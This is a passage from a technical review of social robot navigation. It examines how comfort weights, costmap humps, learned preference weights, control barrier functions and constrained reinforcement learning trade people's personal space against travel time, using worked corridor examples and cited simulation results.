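| 0.2 | 0.50 m | 10.0 s | 0.78 |
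| 0.4 | 0.83 m | 10.1 s | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 m | 10.3 s | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.20 m | 10.3 s | 0.24 |
| 20 | detour | 15.0 s | 0 |

The path changes gradually until w reaches about 0.84, where the robot is as close to the wall as it can get. It then stays the same until w reaches about 19.9, when the robot takes the detour instead of the corridor. A designer who tried weights of 1, 5 and 10 would see identical behaviour and might conclude that the weight hardly mattered. Even in an open hall, with no wall or detour, the returns diminish quickly because the Gaussian curve is so flat far from the person. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 give passing distances of 1.27 m, 1.98 m and 2.49 m there.

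How much time the robot loses by keeping a given clearance also depends on its surroundings. In *Navigating the Crowd*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) compared an MPC planner with no social terms to a version with several. One term is a Gaussian penalty on closeness. Another penalises the force that the robot exerts on people under the social force model, which describes pedestrians as if attractions and repulsions moved them. The remaining terms penalise pointing the robot towards the nearest person, driving fast across that person's path, and turning in front of them instead of behind. Obstacles are a cost in this planner too, and the only hard limits are on the robot's speed and turning rate.

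Trepella and colleagues ran each planner 30 times in each of nine simulated scenarios. In open space, the social version raised the average minimum distance to the closest person from 1.53 m to 1.73 m, and travel time rose from 16.7 s to 18.2 s. In corridors and small rooms, the distance rose from 0.88 m to 0.99 m and the time from 16.5 s to 18.7 s. The robot therefore gained about 13 cm of clearance per extra second in open space but only 5 cm in corridors and small rooms. The comparison is imperfect because the social version also predicts how people will react to the robot, and it reached the goal more often (98% of runs against 87%). Still, the longer travel times seem at odds with the team's conclusion that the social gains didn't affect efficiency.

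They also added the social terms one at a time in a crowded open space. The closeness and social-force penalties improved the results gradually, and the heading terms improved them the most. A designer who raised only the weight on distance would have missed most of the benefit.

Very high comfort weights can keep a robot from reaching its goal in time. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, tested a planner with a weight of 1,000 on two measures of distance to the goal, 5,000 on straying from a reference path and 1,000,000 on closeness to people. The planner models a personal space around each person, which extends further ahead the faster they walk. In 300 simulated corridor trips, the robot never hit anyone, but it ran out of time in 7% of trips with one pedestrian, 22% with four and 59% with seven. A simpler planner that treated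 pedestrians as fixed points never ran out of time, but it collided in 22%, 71% and 82% of trips, respectively.

The weights largely explain the timeouts. The planner looks 4 s ahead, during which the robot can cover at most 8 m of the 14 m to the goal. By the published formulas, that progress lowers the cost by 168,000. Being 0.6 m to the side of one pedestrian for a single 0.1 s step raises it by about 607,000. At the start of a trip, one step within about 1.1 m of a pedestrian's side therefore outweighs all the progress the robot could make in the next 4 s. Mundane used the same weights throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a lower comfort weight would have prevented the timeouts without causing collisions.

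Sharma and How (2024), in *Look Before You Leap*, varied the cost weights for a fast robot that has to overtake pedestrians in a hallway. Their cost combines distance to the goal (weight c₁), the risk of hitting visible people (c₂) and the risk of hitting someone hidden behind the pedestrian in front (c₃). They varied 1/(c₁c₃) in a simulation with traffic lanes and found that average speed was highest at intermediate values. At low values the robot mostly relied on lucky gaps, and at high values it spent its time reducing uncertainty instead of heading for the goal. Less weight on caution therefore does not always make a robot faster. The sweep measured only speed, not how much each setting intruded on pedestrians. 1/(c₁c₃) is also an odd quantity to vary, because doubling all three weights divides it by four but leaves the planner's choices unchanged.

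With the same planner, a robot can switch manoeuvres even if its weights stay fixed. In a simulated 50 m hallway, with c₃ set high, the robot drove around slow pedestrians. When their speed reached roughly 1.25 m/s, their predicted positions spread across the whole width of the hallway. The robot then began to follow them instead, and its travel time rose sharply.

In learned policies, the size of a weight can be misleading. Soualhi and colleagues give their comfort term a weight of 15, but they apply it to the change in intrusion penalty from one step to the next. A robot loses reward when it enters someone's space and gets the same amount back when it leaves. If future rewards counted fully, the two would cancel, and only the intrusion at the start and end of the trip would matter. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which leaves a small net penalty. For example, if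 the robot loses 3 points on entering, leaves ten steps later, and each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, the points it regains are worth about 2.7 and the net loss is 0.3. The weight of 15 alone therefore doesn't show how heavily an intrusion is penalized. Soualhi and colleagues chose this form because it gives a less noisy training signal, and their policy did intrude less.

### Personal space in grid maps

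Many robots plan their routes on a costmap, a grid of cell costs like the one that Sisbot and colleagues used. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), written for users of the open-source Robot Operating System, gives the formula that one common route planner applies to each cell:

cell cost = neutral cost + cost factor × map value

A route's total cost is the neutral cost times the number of cells, plus the factor times the sum of the map values. This is a weighted sum of length and exposure, and the weight is the ratio of the factor to the neutral cost. With a neutral cost of 50 and a factor of 0.8, a cell with a map value of 100 costs 130, so the planner will accept up to 2.6 cells of empty floor to avoid it. The factor multiplies every value in the map, whether it comes from a person or a wall, so a designer who raises it to make the robot more considerate also makes it avoid walls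 more strongly.

Designers often represent personal space in the map as a Gaussian hump around each person and choose its height and width. It is easy to get the combination wrong, because widening the hump without raising it can bring the robot closer to the person. In the corridor example, the discomfort e^(−y²) becomes e^(−y²/s²), where s is the width. With a height of w = 0.8 and s = 1 m, the robot passes at 1.18 m. Doubling the width to 2 m brings it in to the minimum of 0.5 m. A wide hump is nearly flat around its peak, so a small step sideways barely reduces the penalty, and a large one takes too long. Raising the height in proportion to the square of the width avoids the problem. A grid planner adds up the cost of the cells along the whole route instead of scoring only the closest approach, which changes the numbers, but a hump that is too low for its width still brings the robot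 closer.

Wall costs also change the passing distance that a given comfort weight produces. Nav2's *Tuning Guide*, the documentation for a widely used set of robot navigation software, recommends a gentle slope of cost across the entire map so that routes stay in the middle of open spaces, though it notes that very few users set up their maps this way. This is sensible for avoiding walls, but if a person is standing in the middle of a corridor, the slope pushes the robot towards them. If moving y metres off centre adds a wall cost of 0.2y² in the corridor example, the passing distance shrinks from 1.18 m to 0.83 m with the comfort weight unchanged at w = 0.8.

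The number of terms in a cost function can shift the balance between costs even when their weights are equal. In *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments*, Ribeiro, Paes and Macharet (2025) planned routes for a simulated robot whose arm carried a long bar past standing people. They scored discomfort at several points on the robot's base, arm and load. With 95% of the weight on the base, the base kept its distance and the bar swung closer to people. Favouring the bar had the opposite effect. Equal weights produced much the same result as favouring the bar, because the bar had more scored points than the base. Similarly, a planner that sums discomfort over people gives comfort more influence overall when more people are nearby.

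### Whether the comfort term measures comfort

All of these planners minimize a calculated cost that may not match how people feel. *RESONATE* (2026), a project that tests service robots in real settings, still describes the choice of social navigation measures as an open research problem. Its six social measures include time spent in different proxemic zones and total turning, since a robot that keeps changing direction may be hard to predict.

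In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared common numerical measures of robot behaviour with human ratings. They recorded a real robot in eight situations, such as passing, overtaking and a blind turn, with three controller settings in each. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France rated the 24 runs for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early the robot adjusted its motion to avoid people. The researchers checked whether eleven measures, alone or in any combination, sorted the runs into the same groups as the ratings did. They concluded that the measures capture some aspects of the robot's behaviour but do not adequately represent important subjective factors.

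The raters watched overhead animations of the movements, which show speed and distance clearly. A person in a narrow passage with a robot approaching from behind would also notice its noise and bulk. The formulas might therefore match people's feelings less well in person than they did in this survey, although the study can't show whether they would.

A robot can also lower its average social force per step by spending extra time far from people, even if its encounters with them are no better. In the open-space simulations of *Navigating the Crowd*, a learned planner called SARL had the lowest average, 8.04 against 8.17 for the new planner, but it oscillated along the way and took 29.5 s to arrive instead of 18.2 s.

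The user study by Stratton and colleagues tests the comfort term more directly, since its 80 participants shared a room with the robot. Each pair of participants worked alongside five versions of the planner, which had the same cost function and settings and differed only in how they predicted human motion. One version ignored people, so its personal-space term had no effect. Participants reported more discomfort with it than with a version that used a neural network to predict their movements. But a version that assumed people would cooperate with the robot caused about as much discomfort as the one that ignored them. The planner applies the comfort weight to where it predicts people will be, so whether the same weight clearly reduced discomfort depended on the predictions.

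The association between efficient robot motion and discomfort appeared in Toulouse but not in Michigan. Participants in Michigan reported more discomfort overall, even though their robot weighed 24.5 kg and the one in Toulouse weighed 226.8 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore and reached around it, and that it then got stuck near where they needed to work. Because the two sites used different robots and the Michigan participants were younger, these results don't establish a difference between American and French attitudes to robots.

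Preferences also vary within a single site. *Look Further* (2026) asked 42 people to judge a delivery robot in a residential hallway for safety, smoothness and politeness. The researchers were interested in robots that change lanes well before they come near anyone's personal space. At blind corners, no way of moving did significantly better than the others, and participants' preferences varied. A single weight fitted to their average opinion might suit few of them. A penalty that begins a metre or two from a person also cannot capture a preference about what the robot does ten metres away.

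### Learning the weights from people

If people prefer different trade-offs between comfort and speed, the robot could let them choose. Researchers can avoid retraining a policy for each new set of weights by training it on many sets, with the current set as an input. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) does this for three preferences: keeping a distance, with a quadratic penalty within 2 m of a person; arriving quickly, with a constant penalty per step; and imitating demonstrated behaviour. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) also translates people's preferences and the robot's current surroundings into a set of weights. It treats collision avoidance and reaching the goal as core requirements, separate from the preferences about speed and closeness.

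Few people could say how many seconds a unit of intrusion is worth, so researchers also infer weights from behaviour. In *Robot Local Navigation with Learned Social Cost Functions*, Pérez-Higueras, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that would explain a set of demonstrations. A common version assumes that a demonstrator picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−cost), so lower-cost plans are more likely but not certain. The algorithm then searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. It raises a weight if the demonstrations contain less of the weighted quantity than the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain more.

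This works well if people trade time against intrusion at a steady rate. Suppose instead that they want the original corridor robot to be as quick as possible while keeping intrusion at 4 or below. They will always demonstrate plan B, which takes 13 s with an intrusion of 4. With both weights at zero, the model assigns all three plans equal probability and predicts an average time of 12.7 s and an average intrusion of 3.3. Plan B is higher on both, so the algorithm's update would lower both weights, but they stay at zero if negative weights are not allowed. The fitted model therefore represents the demonstrators' choices as random, although they followed the same clear rule every time.

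Asking people to compare plans in pairs gives more information. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

probability of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of X − cost of Y))

People with the same limit in mind prefer B to A, B to C and C to A. If the cost is travel time plus w times intrusion, and each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting w is about 0.96. The model then predicts a 25% chance that people prefer B to A and a 14% chance that they prefer B to C, when in fact they always choose B. A planner with this weight chooses plan C. More answers about the same three plans would not help, because with this form of cost no weight makes B the best plan.

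The contradictory answers can still alert the designer that people may be applying a limit. If the cost penalises only intrusion above 4, any weight over 2.5 reproduces all three preferences. But the designer has to think of adding such a term, and the algorithm has to learn the threshold of 4 as well as the weight.

People who rank comfort above speed cause a different problem. They prefer C to B and B to A, and any w above 1.5 puts the plans in that order. Every increase in w makes their answers more probable, so no value fits best, and the fitted weight depends on when the algorithm stops or how strongly it discourages large weights. If the fitted weight is 5, a 20 s plan with no intrusion scores 20, and a 10 s plan with an intrusion of 1 scores 15. The robot picks the lower score and intrudes, although the people who trained it would have chosen the longer route. A higher weight would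 correct this choice, but for any finite weight, a long enough detour would lead to the same mistake.

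## Control barrier functions as hard constraints

A hard limit on distance stops the planner from trading a person's space for a shorter trip. But the robot has to respect the limit at every moment, and it can be well outside the limit and still be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. A control barrier function addresses this by limiting how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin.

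### The barrier condition

The designer first writes the margin as a function h of the state x, which covers the positions of the robot and nearby people and sometimes their speeds. The safe set contains every state with

h(x) ≥ 0

and its boundary is where h = 0. The barrier condition then limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The positive rate γ, measured per second, limits how fast the margin h may fall. With γ = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 2 per second when it is 2, at up to 0.1 per second when it is 0.1, and not at all at the boundary, where it is 0.

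This condition keeps the robot in the safe set because it limits how fast the margin can shrink. If the robot always uses up its margin as fast as the condition permits, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Any robot that meets the condition stays on or above that curve, so a margin that starts positive remains positive.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the field and gives the general theorem, which allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 in place of γh, and requires h to be smooth with a non-zero gradient on the boundary. The idea goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricts h only at the boundary. Some later methods prohibited any fall in h, even away from the boundary, which is stricter than necessary and would stop the corridor robot from ever moving closer to the person.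 The modern condition lets the robot approach, but limits how fast h can fall more tightly as h nears zero. If a shove or a modelling error puts the robot outside the safe set, h is negative, so −γh is positive and the condition requires the robot to move back towards the set.

### Filtering a command

Suppose the corridor robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a standing person and, for now, that it can change its velocity instantly. If d is its distance from the person in metres, the margin is h = d − 0.5. This falls at the robot's approach speed v, so with γ = 1 per second the barrier condition becomes

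v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may approach the person at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. At 1 m/s, it can keep its speed until it is 1.5 m from the person. Its distance t seconds after that point is 0.5 + e^(−t) metres, which is 0.87 m after 1 s and 0.55 m after 3 s.

A safety filter enforces the condition on commands from another program. The planner proposes a command u_des, and the filter replaces it with the command u that solves

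minimise ½‖u − u_des‖²
subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −γh

The filter's optimization problem is a quadratic program because the cost is quadratic and, for most robot models, the constraint is linear in the command. Each additional person adds one linear constraint. The cost measures only the change to the proposed command, so no benefit from moving closer to a person can loosen the limit. Because the filter needs only the proposed command, a designer can also place it after a learned policy trained without hard limits.

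If the proposed command already meets the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, in this example, it removes only the excess approach speed. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the person and the planner proposes 1 m/s at 45° to the line between them. The approach and sideways speeds are then both 0.71 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, which carries the robot past the person. If the planner proposes driving straight at the person, there is no sideways speed, so the robot gradually slows to a stop in front of them, which can end in deadlock.

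### When the robot cannot brake instantly

Real robots need time to change speed, so the command is often an acceleration. The margin d − 0.5 then no longer works as a barrier. Its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the acceleration, so no command can affect whether the condition holds at that instant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the general requirement that the command must appear in the first derivative of h.

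The margin can also be positive when the robot can no longer brake in time. Suppose the corridor robot can brake at 1 m/s² and is heading straight for the person at 1.5 m/s from 1 m away. Its margin is 0.5 m, but it needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 m to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent contact.

One solution is to include the speed in the barrier. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use a braking barrier from earlier work on teams of robots:

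h = √(2A(d − D)) − closing speed

D is the minimum distance and A is the available braking. The square root is the highest speed from which the robot can still stop at distance D. If the person may accelerate towards the robot, Wu and colleagues subtract the person's maximum acceleration from the robot's braking. They assume people accelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s², which would reduce A from 1 to 0.5 m/s² for the corridor robot.

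| Distance | Instant speed changes, γ = 1 per second | Braking at 1 m/s², person standing | Same braking, person may accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.73 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.32 m/s |

The last two columns show the edge of the safe set, and the barrier condition also limits how quickly the robot may approach that edge. All the figures are closing speeds, so they include the person's own movement. If someone 1 m away is walking towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.09 m/s or faster to stay within the limit in the last column.

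Another solution is to apply the barrier condition twice, as Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026) do in *Can I join you?*, a study of humanoid robots that make room for a newcomer to their group. The first application produces a new margin, the rate of change of h plus α₁h. The second limits how fast this margin may fall, with a gain α₂, which gives a constraint on acceleration. This constraint can require harder braking than the robot is capable of. With both gains at 1, the corridor robot's acceleration towards the person must be at most (d − 0.5) − 2v. At 1 m and 0.5 m/s, it has to brake at 0.5 m/s², which it can do. At 2 m and 1.5 m/s, it has to brake at 1.5 m/s², which is more than it can manage, although full braking would stop it safely 0.875 m from the person.

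Ames and colleagues describe a construction that does take the limits into account. The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving, and sets h to the smallest clearance the robot would have while performing it. For full braking in the corridor, h is d − 0.5 − v²/2. Under mild conditions, the emergency manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set, so the filter has at least one valid command. But for complicated robots, calculating this h and its gradient can take a lot of computation.

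### Comparison with a plain distance limit

An MPC planner can require d ≥ 0.5 at every predicted step. This limit has no effect until a candidate trajectory would cross it. If the corridor robot drives at 1 m/s and looks only 0.4 s ahead, the limit first affects its plans 0.9 m from the person. The robot then has 0.4 m left before it reaches the limit, but it needs 0.5 m to stop. A longer lookahead would solve this but takes more computation.

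Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, put a barrier inside the planner instead. For a planner that works in steps, the condition is

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

In this form, γ is the largest fraction of the margin h that the robot may use up in one step. At γ = 1, the condition only requires h to be at least zero at the next step, which is essentially the plain distance limit. Each simulation step lasts 0.2 s, so γ = 0.2 corresponds to a rate of about 1.1 per second in the continuous form.

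They steered a simulated point robot around a fixed round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 m.

| Constraint | Steps of lookahead | Closest distance to obstacle | Mean computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 1.48 m | 0.028 s |
| Barrier, γ = 0.3 | 5 | 0.44 m | 0.028 s |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0.11 m | 0.028 s |
| Distance limit | 5 | no solution | – |
| Distance limit | 7 | 0.00 m | 0.033 s |
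| Distance limit | 30 | 0.00 m | 0.062 s |

Even with 30 steps of lookahead, the planner with a distance limit went up to the obstacle because its cost function did not reward extra clearance. The barrier made the robot turn earlier, and with γ = 0.2 the robot used the least control effort of all the settings. Lookahead still matters with a barrier. With γ = 0.4, the robot reached its goal in the time allowed when it had eight steps of lookahead, but with only one step it turned late and did not.

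The obstacle in this test did not move. *Flexible Active Safety Motion Control for Robotic Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) argues that avoiding obstacles early is especially valuable when they move fast, but that a single fixed γ is inflexible and may leave the planner without a solution.

### How γ trades caution against speed

The value of γ changes how the robot approaches the boundary, but not where the boundary lies. The corridor robot illustrates this if it starts 3 m from the person at 1 m/s and can change speed instantly.

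| γ (per second) | Starts slowing at | Allowed speed at 1 m | Time to get within 0.6 m | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 6.5 s | 0.5 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 3.8 s | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.8 s | 0.5 m |

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the permitted rate of decay as a tuning parameter. The filter intervenes early when the rate is low and only at the last moment when it is high. A designer who uses a hard constraint therefore still has to trade caution against speed, much as when choosing a penalty weight.

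The robot's behaviour depends on the formula for h as well as the value of γ. The margins d − 0.5 and d² − 0.25 describe the same safe set, but with γ = 1 per second, the first allows 1.5 m/s at 2 m and the second allows only 0.94 m/s.

A low γ also gives some protection against errors in the robot model. Wu and colleagues simulated a heavy drone flying towards a goal while a person walked straight at it, with the filter set to assume stronger braking than the drone had. Their condition uses γh³ instead of γh, so their values of γ are not comparable with the ones above. At γ = 1, the filter at some point had no valid command in 1% of encounters. This rose to 13% at γ = 3 and 100% at γ = 30. At γ = 30, the drone also came closer than the required 1 m in 48% of encounters, at worst 0.75 m from the person. With the correct braking figure, it stayed at least 1 m away at every γ.

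In *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2024) varied γ in 500 simulated crossings with five pedestrians who did not react to the robot. They compared a hard barrier over the whole lookahead, a softened barrier with a penalty on slack, and a softened barrier combined with a looser hard barrier on a single step. The table gives the collision rate and average travel time for an acceleration-controlled robot.

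| γ per step of 0.2 s | Hard barrier | Softened barrier | Softened, with one hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 26.2%, 16.7 s | 4.8%, 13.5 s | 0.4%, 14.4 s |
| 0.10 | 31.6%, 14.9 s | 22.4%, 12.2 s | 3.4%, 13.6 s |
| 0.12 | 37.6%, 13.8 s | 36.0%, 11.6 s | 4.6%, 13.3 s |

A lower γ meant fewer collisions and longer trips in all three designs. A plain distance limit with an extra margin of 0.2 m did much worse, with collisions in 63.6% of trips. The hard barrier did worse than the softened one; its program had no solution an average of 14 to 22 times per trip. The combined design had the fewest collisions, though its advantage depended on the robot. On a second robot, controlled by speed and turning rate, it reached the goal without a collision in 98.2% of trips at γ = 0.08, compared with 98.0% for the softened barrier alone. Lu and colleagues also ran the combined design on a real robot,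 which reached its target among pedestrians without hitting anyone, but they report no collision rate for it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem describes a mathematical model, so the guarantee for a real robot is only as good as these assumptions:

- The robot moves as the model predicts. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a barrier built on a simplified vehicle model in a racing simulation with more realistic dynamics. The car was unsafe in 29% to 35% of episodes.
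- The sensors detect people and measure their positions accurately. If the corridor robot overestimates its distance by 0.2 m, it may come within 0.3 m of the person while its calculated margin remains positive. The designer can add the largest expected error to the minimum distance, but that does not help with a person whom the robot fails to detect.
- People stay within the assumed limits on their motion. A slow robot cannot keep its distance from someone who runs at it, whatever γ is. Lu and colleagues prove safety only for fixed obstacles, and say that they cannot guarantee it when the safe set moves with the pedestrians.
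- The program has a solution at every step, within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and steering.

Many of the proofs also assume that the filter updates its command continuously, whereas a real filter holds each command for a fraction of a second. Wu and colleagues add 5 cm to every minimum distance as a precaution, but do not calculate how far the robot might stray between updates.

The filter also needs the right list of limits. In the simulated warehouse of Wu and colleagues, drones had to stay further from people than ground robots did, and robots with hazardous loads had to stay further still. Their filter derives these limits from an ontology, a formal description of classes and the relations between them. If the ontology classifies a new machine as a drone, the rules for drones apply automatically. A filter with handwritten tables worked about as well for the robots and loads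 in its tables. With unfamiliar robots, loads or combinations, the table-based filter broke at least one distance rule in 89% to 100% of episodes. The ontology-based filter broke a rule in 20% to 40% of the same episodes, for a different reason.

### Proofs that the program has a solution

Two papers from late 2026 prove that a filter can always find a valid command in certain situations, despite limits on what the robot can do. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), in *SC3BF*, consider a car-like robot with limited speed, acceleration and steering. They start from the collision cone, the set of relative velocities that point at an obstacle. An earlier barrier prohibited all of these, however slow or distant the approach. The new barrier permits a closing speed of up to

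c = κ × (tangent distance)^p × (robot speed)²

and applies the cone only to the excess. The tangent distance is the length of a line from the robot that just touches the safety circle around the obstacle, and κ and p are constants. They prove that for any positive limits on the robot, and any bound on the obstacle's speed, some positive κ leaves the filter with a valid command in every safe state. With p = 1, they also give a formula for such a κ.

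The proof covers one round obstacle that moves at a constant velocity. In simulations with 20, 50 and 100 moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 92%, 67% and 27% of runs with the new barrier, compared with 84%, 48% and 17% with the best of three earlier barriers. The new barrier also changed the planner's commands less than half as much as any of the earlier ones. The failures include collisions, unsolvable optimization programs and runs that took too long, so the success rates alone do not show how often the guarantee failed with many obstacles.

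The allowance grows with the square of the robot's speed, so a robot heading straight for a stationary obstacle can be outside the safe set at a low speed and inside it at a higher one. With the constants from the p = 1 simulations, a robot 5 m from the obstacle crosses into the safe set at about 1.1 m/s. This makes sense for a vehicle that swerves more effectively at speed, but a person might not feel reassured by a robot that relies on a late swerve.

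For robots that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit, Wu and colleagues proved that each distance constraint on its own has a valid command in every state that is safe for that constraint, provided the filter does not overestimate a robot's braking. But the constraints may not be solvable together. Suppose two robots approach a third from opposite sides. Each pairwise barrier is calculated as if the middle robot will devote all its braking to that pair. Wu and colleagues prove that all three barriers can be positive when two of the robots can no longer keep their minimum distance. Calculating the barriers with weaker braking helps small teams, but for any fixed reduction, a large enough team has the same problem.

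Such conflicts explain the remaining violations in the warehouse. Each 12 m by 12 m area contained eight robots and four people who ignored them. Violations occurred in 22% of the 40 s episodes with one area and in 70% with four areas joined together. All 466 violations examined began within a second of a conflict between constraints. Most were shallow, with a median deepest intrusion of 10% to 17% of the required distance. In more than half of them, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began. Training a policy to work with the filter reduced the share of episodes with a violation to 12% with one area, but only to 65% with four.

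Combining the constraints into one barrier reduces conflicts between them. Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025), in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, merge the margins h₁, h₂, … for thousands of nearby points into a soft minimum:

h = −(1/κ) × log(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + …)

In this formula, κ controls how closely h follows the smallest margin. With two margins of 0.5 and κ = 10, h is 0.43, so the approximation is slightly cautious. A second constraint keeps the drone's thrust positive. The paper argues that the two constraints can conflict only in a set of states with zero volume, which the drone can leave immediately by turning. But the method puts no general limits on the drone's commands, so the drone might need to turn faster than a real one can.

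Vamsi and colleagues keep the limits on steering and motors hard but let the filter relax the barrier, so their program has a solution in every state. A solution therefore no longer guarantees safety, but the vehicle can always carry out the command. In 200 simulated racing layouts at 4 m/s, the planner was unsafe in 12 without the filter and in none with it.

### Comfort as a barrier

A designer can write a comfort distance as a barrier by changing one number. With a limit of 1.2 m, the outer edge of the personal zone according to Francis and colleagues, the margin becomes d − 1.2. With γ = 1 per second, the corridor robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 2 m away, instead of 1.5 m/s, and its own movement never brings it closer than 1.2 m.

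A hard limit behaves differently from a comfort weight when space is short. In the earlier passing example, the wall kept the robot within 1.2 m of the person. A minimum distance of 1.2 m would delay the robot by 0.3 s. A minimum of 1.25 m would block the route and force the robot to take the 15 s detour, even though the extra 5 cm would hardly affect the person's comfort.

A comfort barrier can also make a robot behave awkwardly when people choose to come closer. If somebody steps up to take a parcel from it and stands 0.8 m away, the margin is −0.4, and the barrier condition requires the robot to back away at 0.4 m/s. That makes sense if the limit represents danger, but it is unhelpful when the person wants the parcel.

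Results from *RESONATE* suggest that a minimum distance would work poorly as a hard constraint for comfort. ORCA and a planner based on social forces kept the most respectful distances in crowded scenes, but each succeeded in only one of five runs through a narrow turn. In the tightest scenes, some planners that sample many trajectories spent much of their time in people's intimate space, yet they often ranked among human raters' favorites. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe barriers as mainly geometric, and use them to prevent collisions while leaving social preferences in the cost.

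Lowering γ may be a better way to use a barrier for comfort. It makes the robot approach more slowly without closing off narrow passages, although it cannot encode preferences such as passing on the right.

A barrier also restricts the robot at each moment, whereas the intrusion score in the original corridor example adds up over a whole trip. To cap the total at 4, the designer would have to add the running total to the state and set h to 4 minus the intrusion so far. The robot could then intrude freely at first but less and less as it used up its allowance, so how considerately it treated one person would depend on how much it had already intruded on others.

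## Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to keep the robot's total intrusion over a trip within a limit. The trained policy needs no extra program to enforce the limit, but nothing checks it during a trip. The limit also usually applies only to the average across trips, so a single trip can exceed it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the reward r on each step and adds a cost c, which is never negative, and a limit d on its total. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the usual form:

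maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all trips the policy might produce. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, an intrusion 70 steps into a trip counts about half as much as one at the start, and it is hard to justify giving less weight to people the robot meets later. Yao and colleagues state their constraint in terms of the undiscounted sum of intrusion.

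### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the corridor robot must be as fast as possible while keeping its average intrusion at 4 or below. Plan B meets the limit on every trip and takes 13 s. But the robot is faster on average if it chooses plan A on two thirds of its trips and plan C on the rest. Its average intrusion is then ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 0 = 4, and its average time is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 15 = 11.7 s.

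Two thirds of the people in the corridor experience an intrusion of 6 and the others experience none, so the average is 4 even though no single trip has that value. A hard limit of 4 on each plan would rule out the intrusions of 6. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, consider limits on the average to be suitable for costs such as wear or battery use. Those costs add up within one machine, whereas discomfort is spread over different people. Someone the robot brushes past gains nothing from its detour around somebody else.

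Random choice also removes the dent in the Pareto front that made plan B unreachable for a weighted sum. If the robot chooses randomly between two plans, its average time and intrusion lie on the straight line between them. Choosing A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time takes 13 s on average, the same as B, with an average intrusion of only 2.4, so B is no longer on the front once random policies are allowed. The same holds in any CMDP, because a mixture of two policies has the weighted average of their rewards and costs. The achievable combinations therefore form a convex set, and a single weight on cost is enough to identify the best of them.

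For the corridor that price is 5/6 of a second per unit of intrusion, the weight at which A and C tie.

### How Lagrangian training finds the price

Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so Lagrangian methods adjust it during training. The version that Yao and colleagues use builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. It repeats these steps:

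1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of simulated steps, and the program records reward and cost separately.
2. Two networks, called critics, learn to predict the future from a given state. One estimates the total reward still to come, and the other estimates the total cost.
3. For each action taken, the program calculates a reward advantage A_R, which is how much more reward followed than the first critic expected. It calculates a cost advantage A_C from the second critic in the same way.
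4. It combines them, using the current Lagrange multiplier λ, into (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
5. It changes the policy so that actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
6. It compares the average cost per episode with the limit and sets λ to λ + η × (average cost − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the price moves.

Suppose squeezing past somebody has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4. At λ = 0 the combined advantage is 0.5, so the robot learns to squeeze past more often. The combined advantage falls to 0.05 at λ = 1 and to −0.1 at λ = 2, where the robot learns to squeeze past less often. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises.

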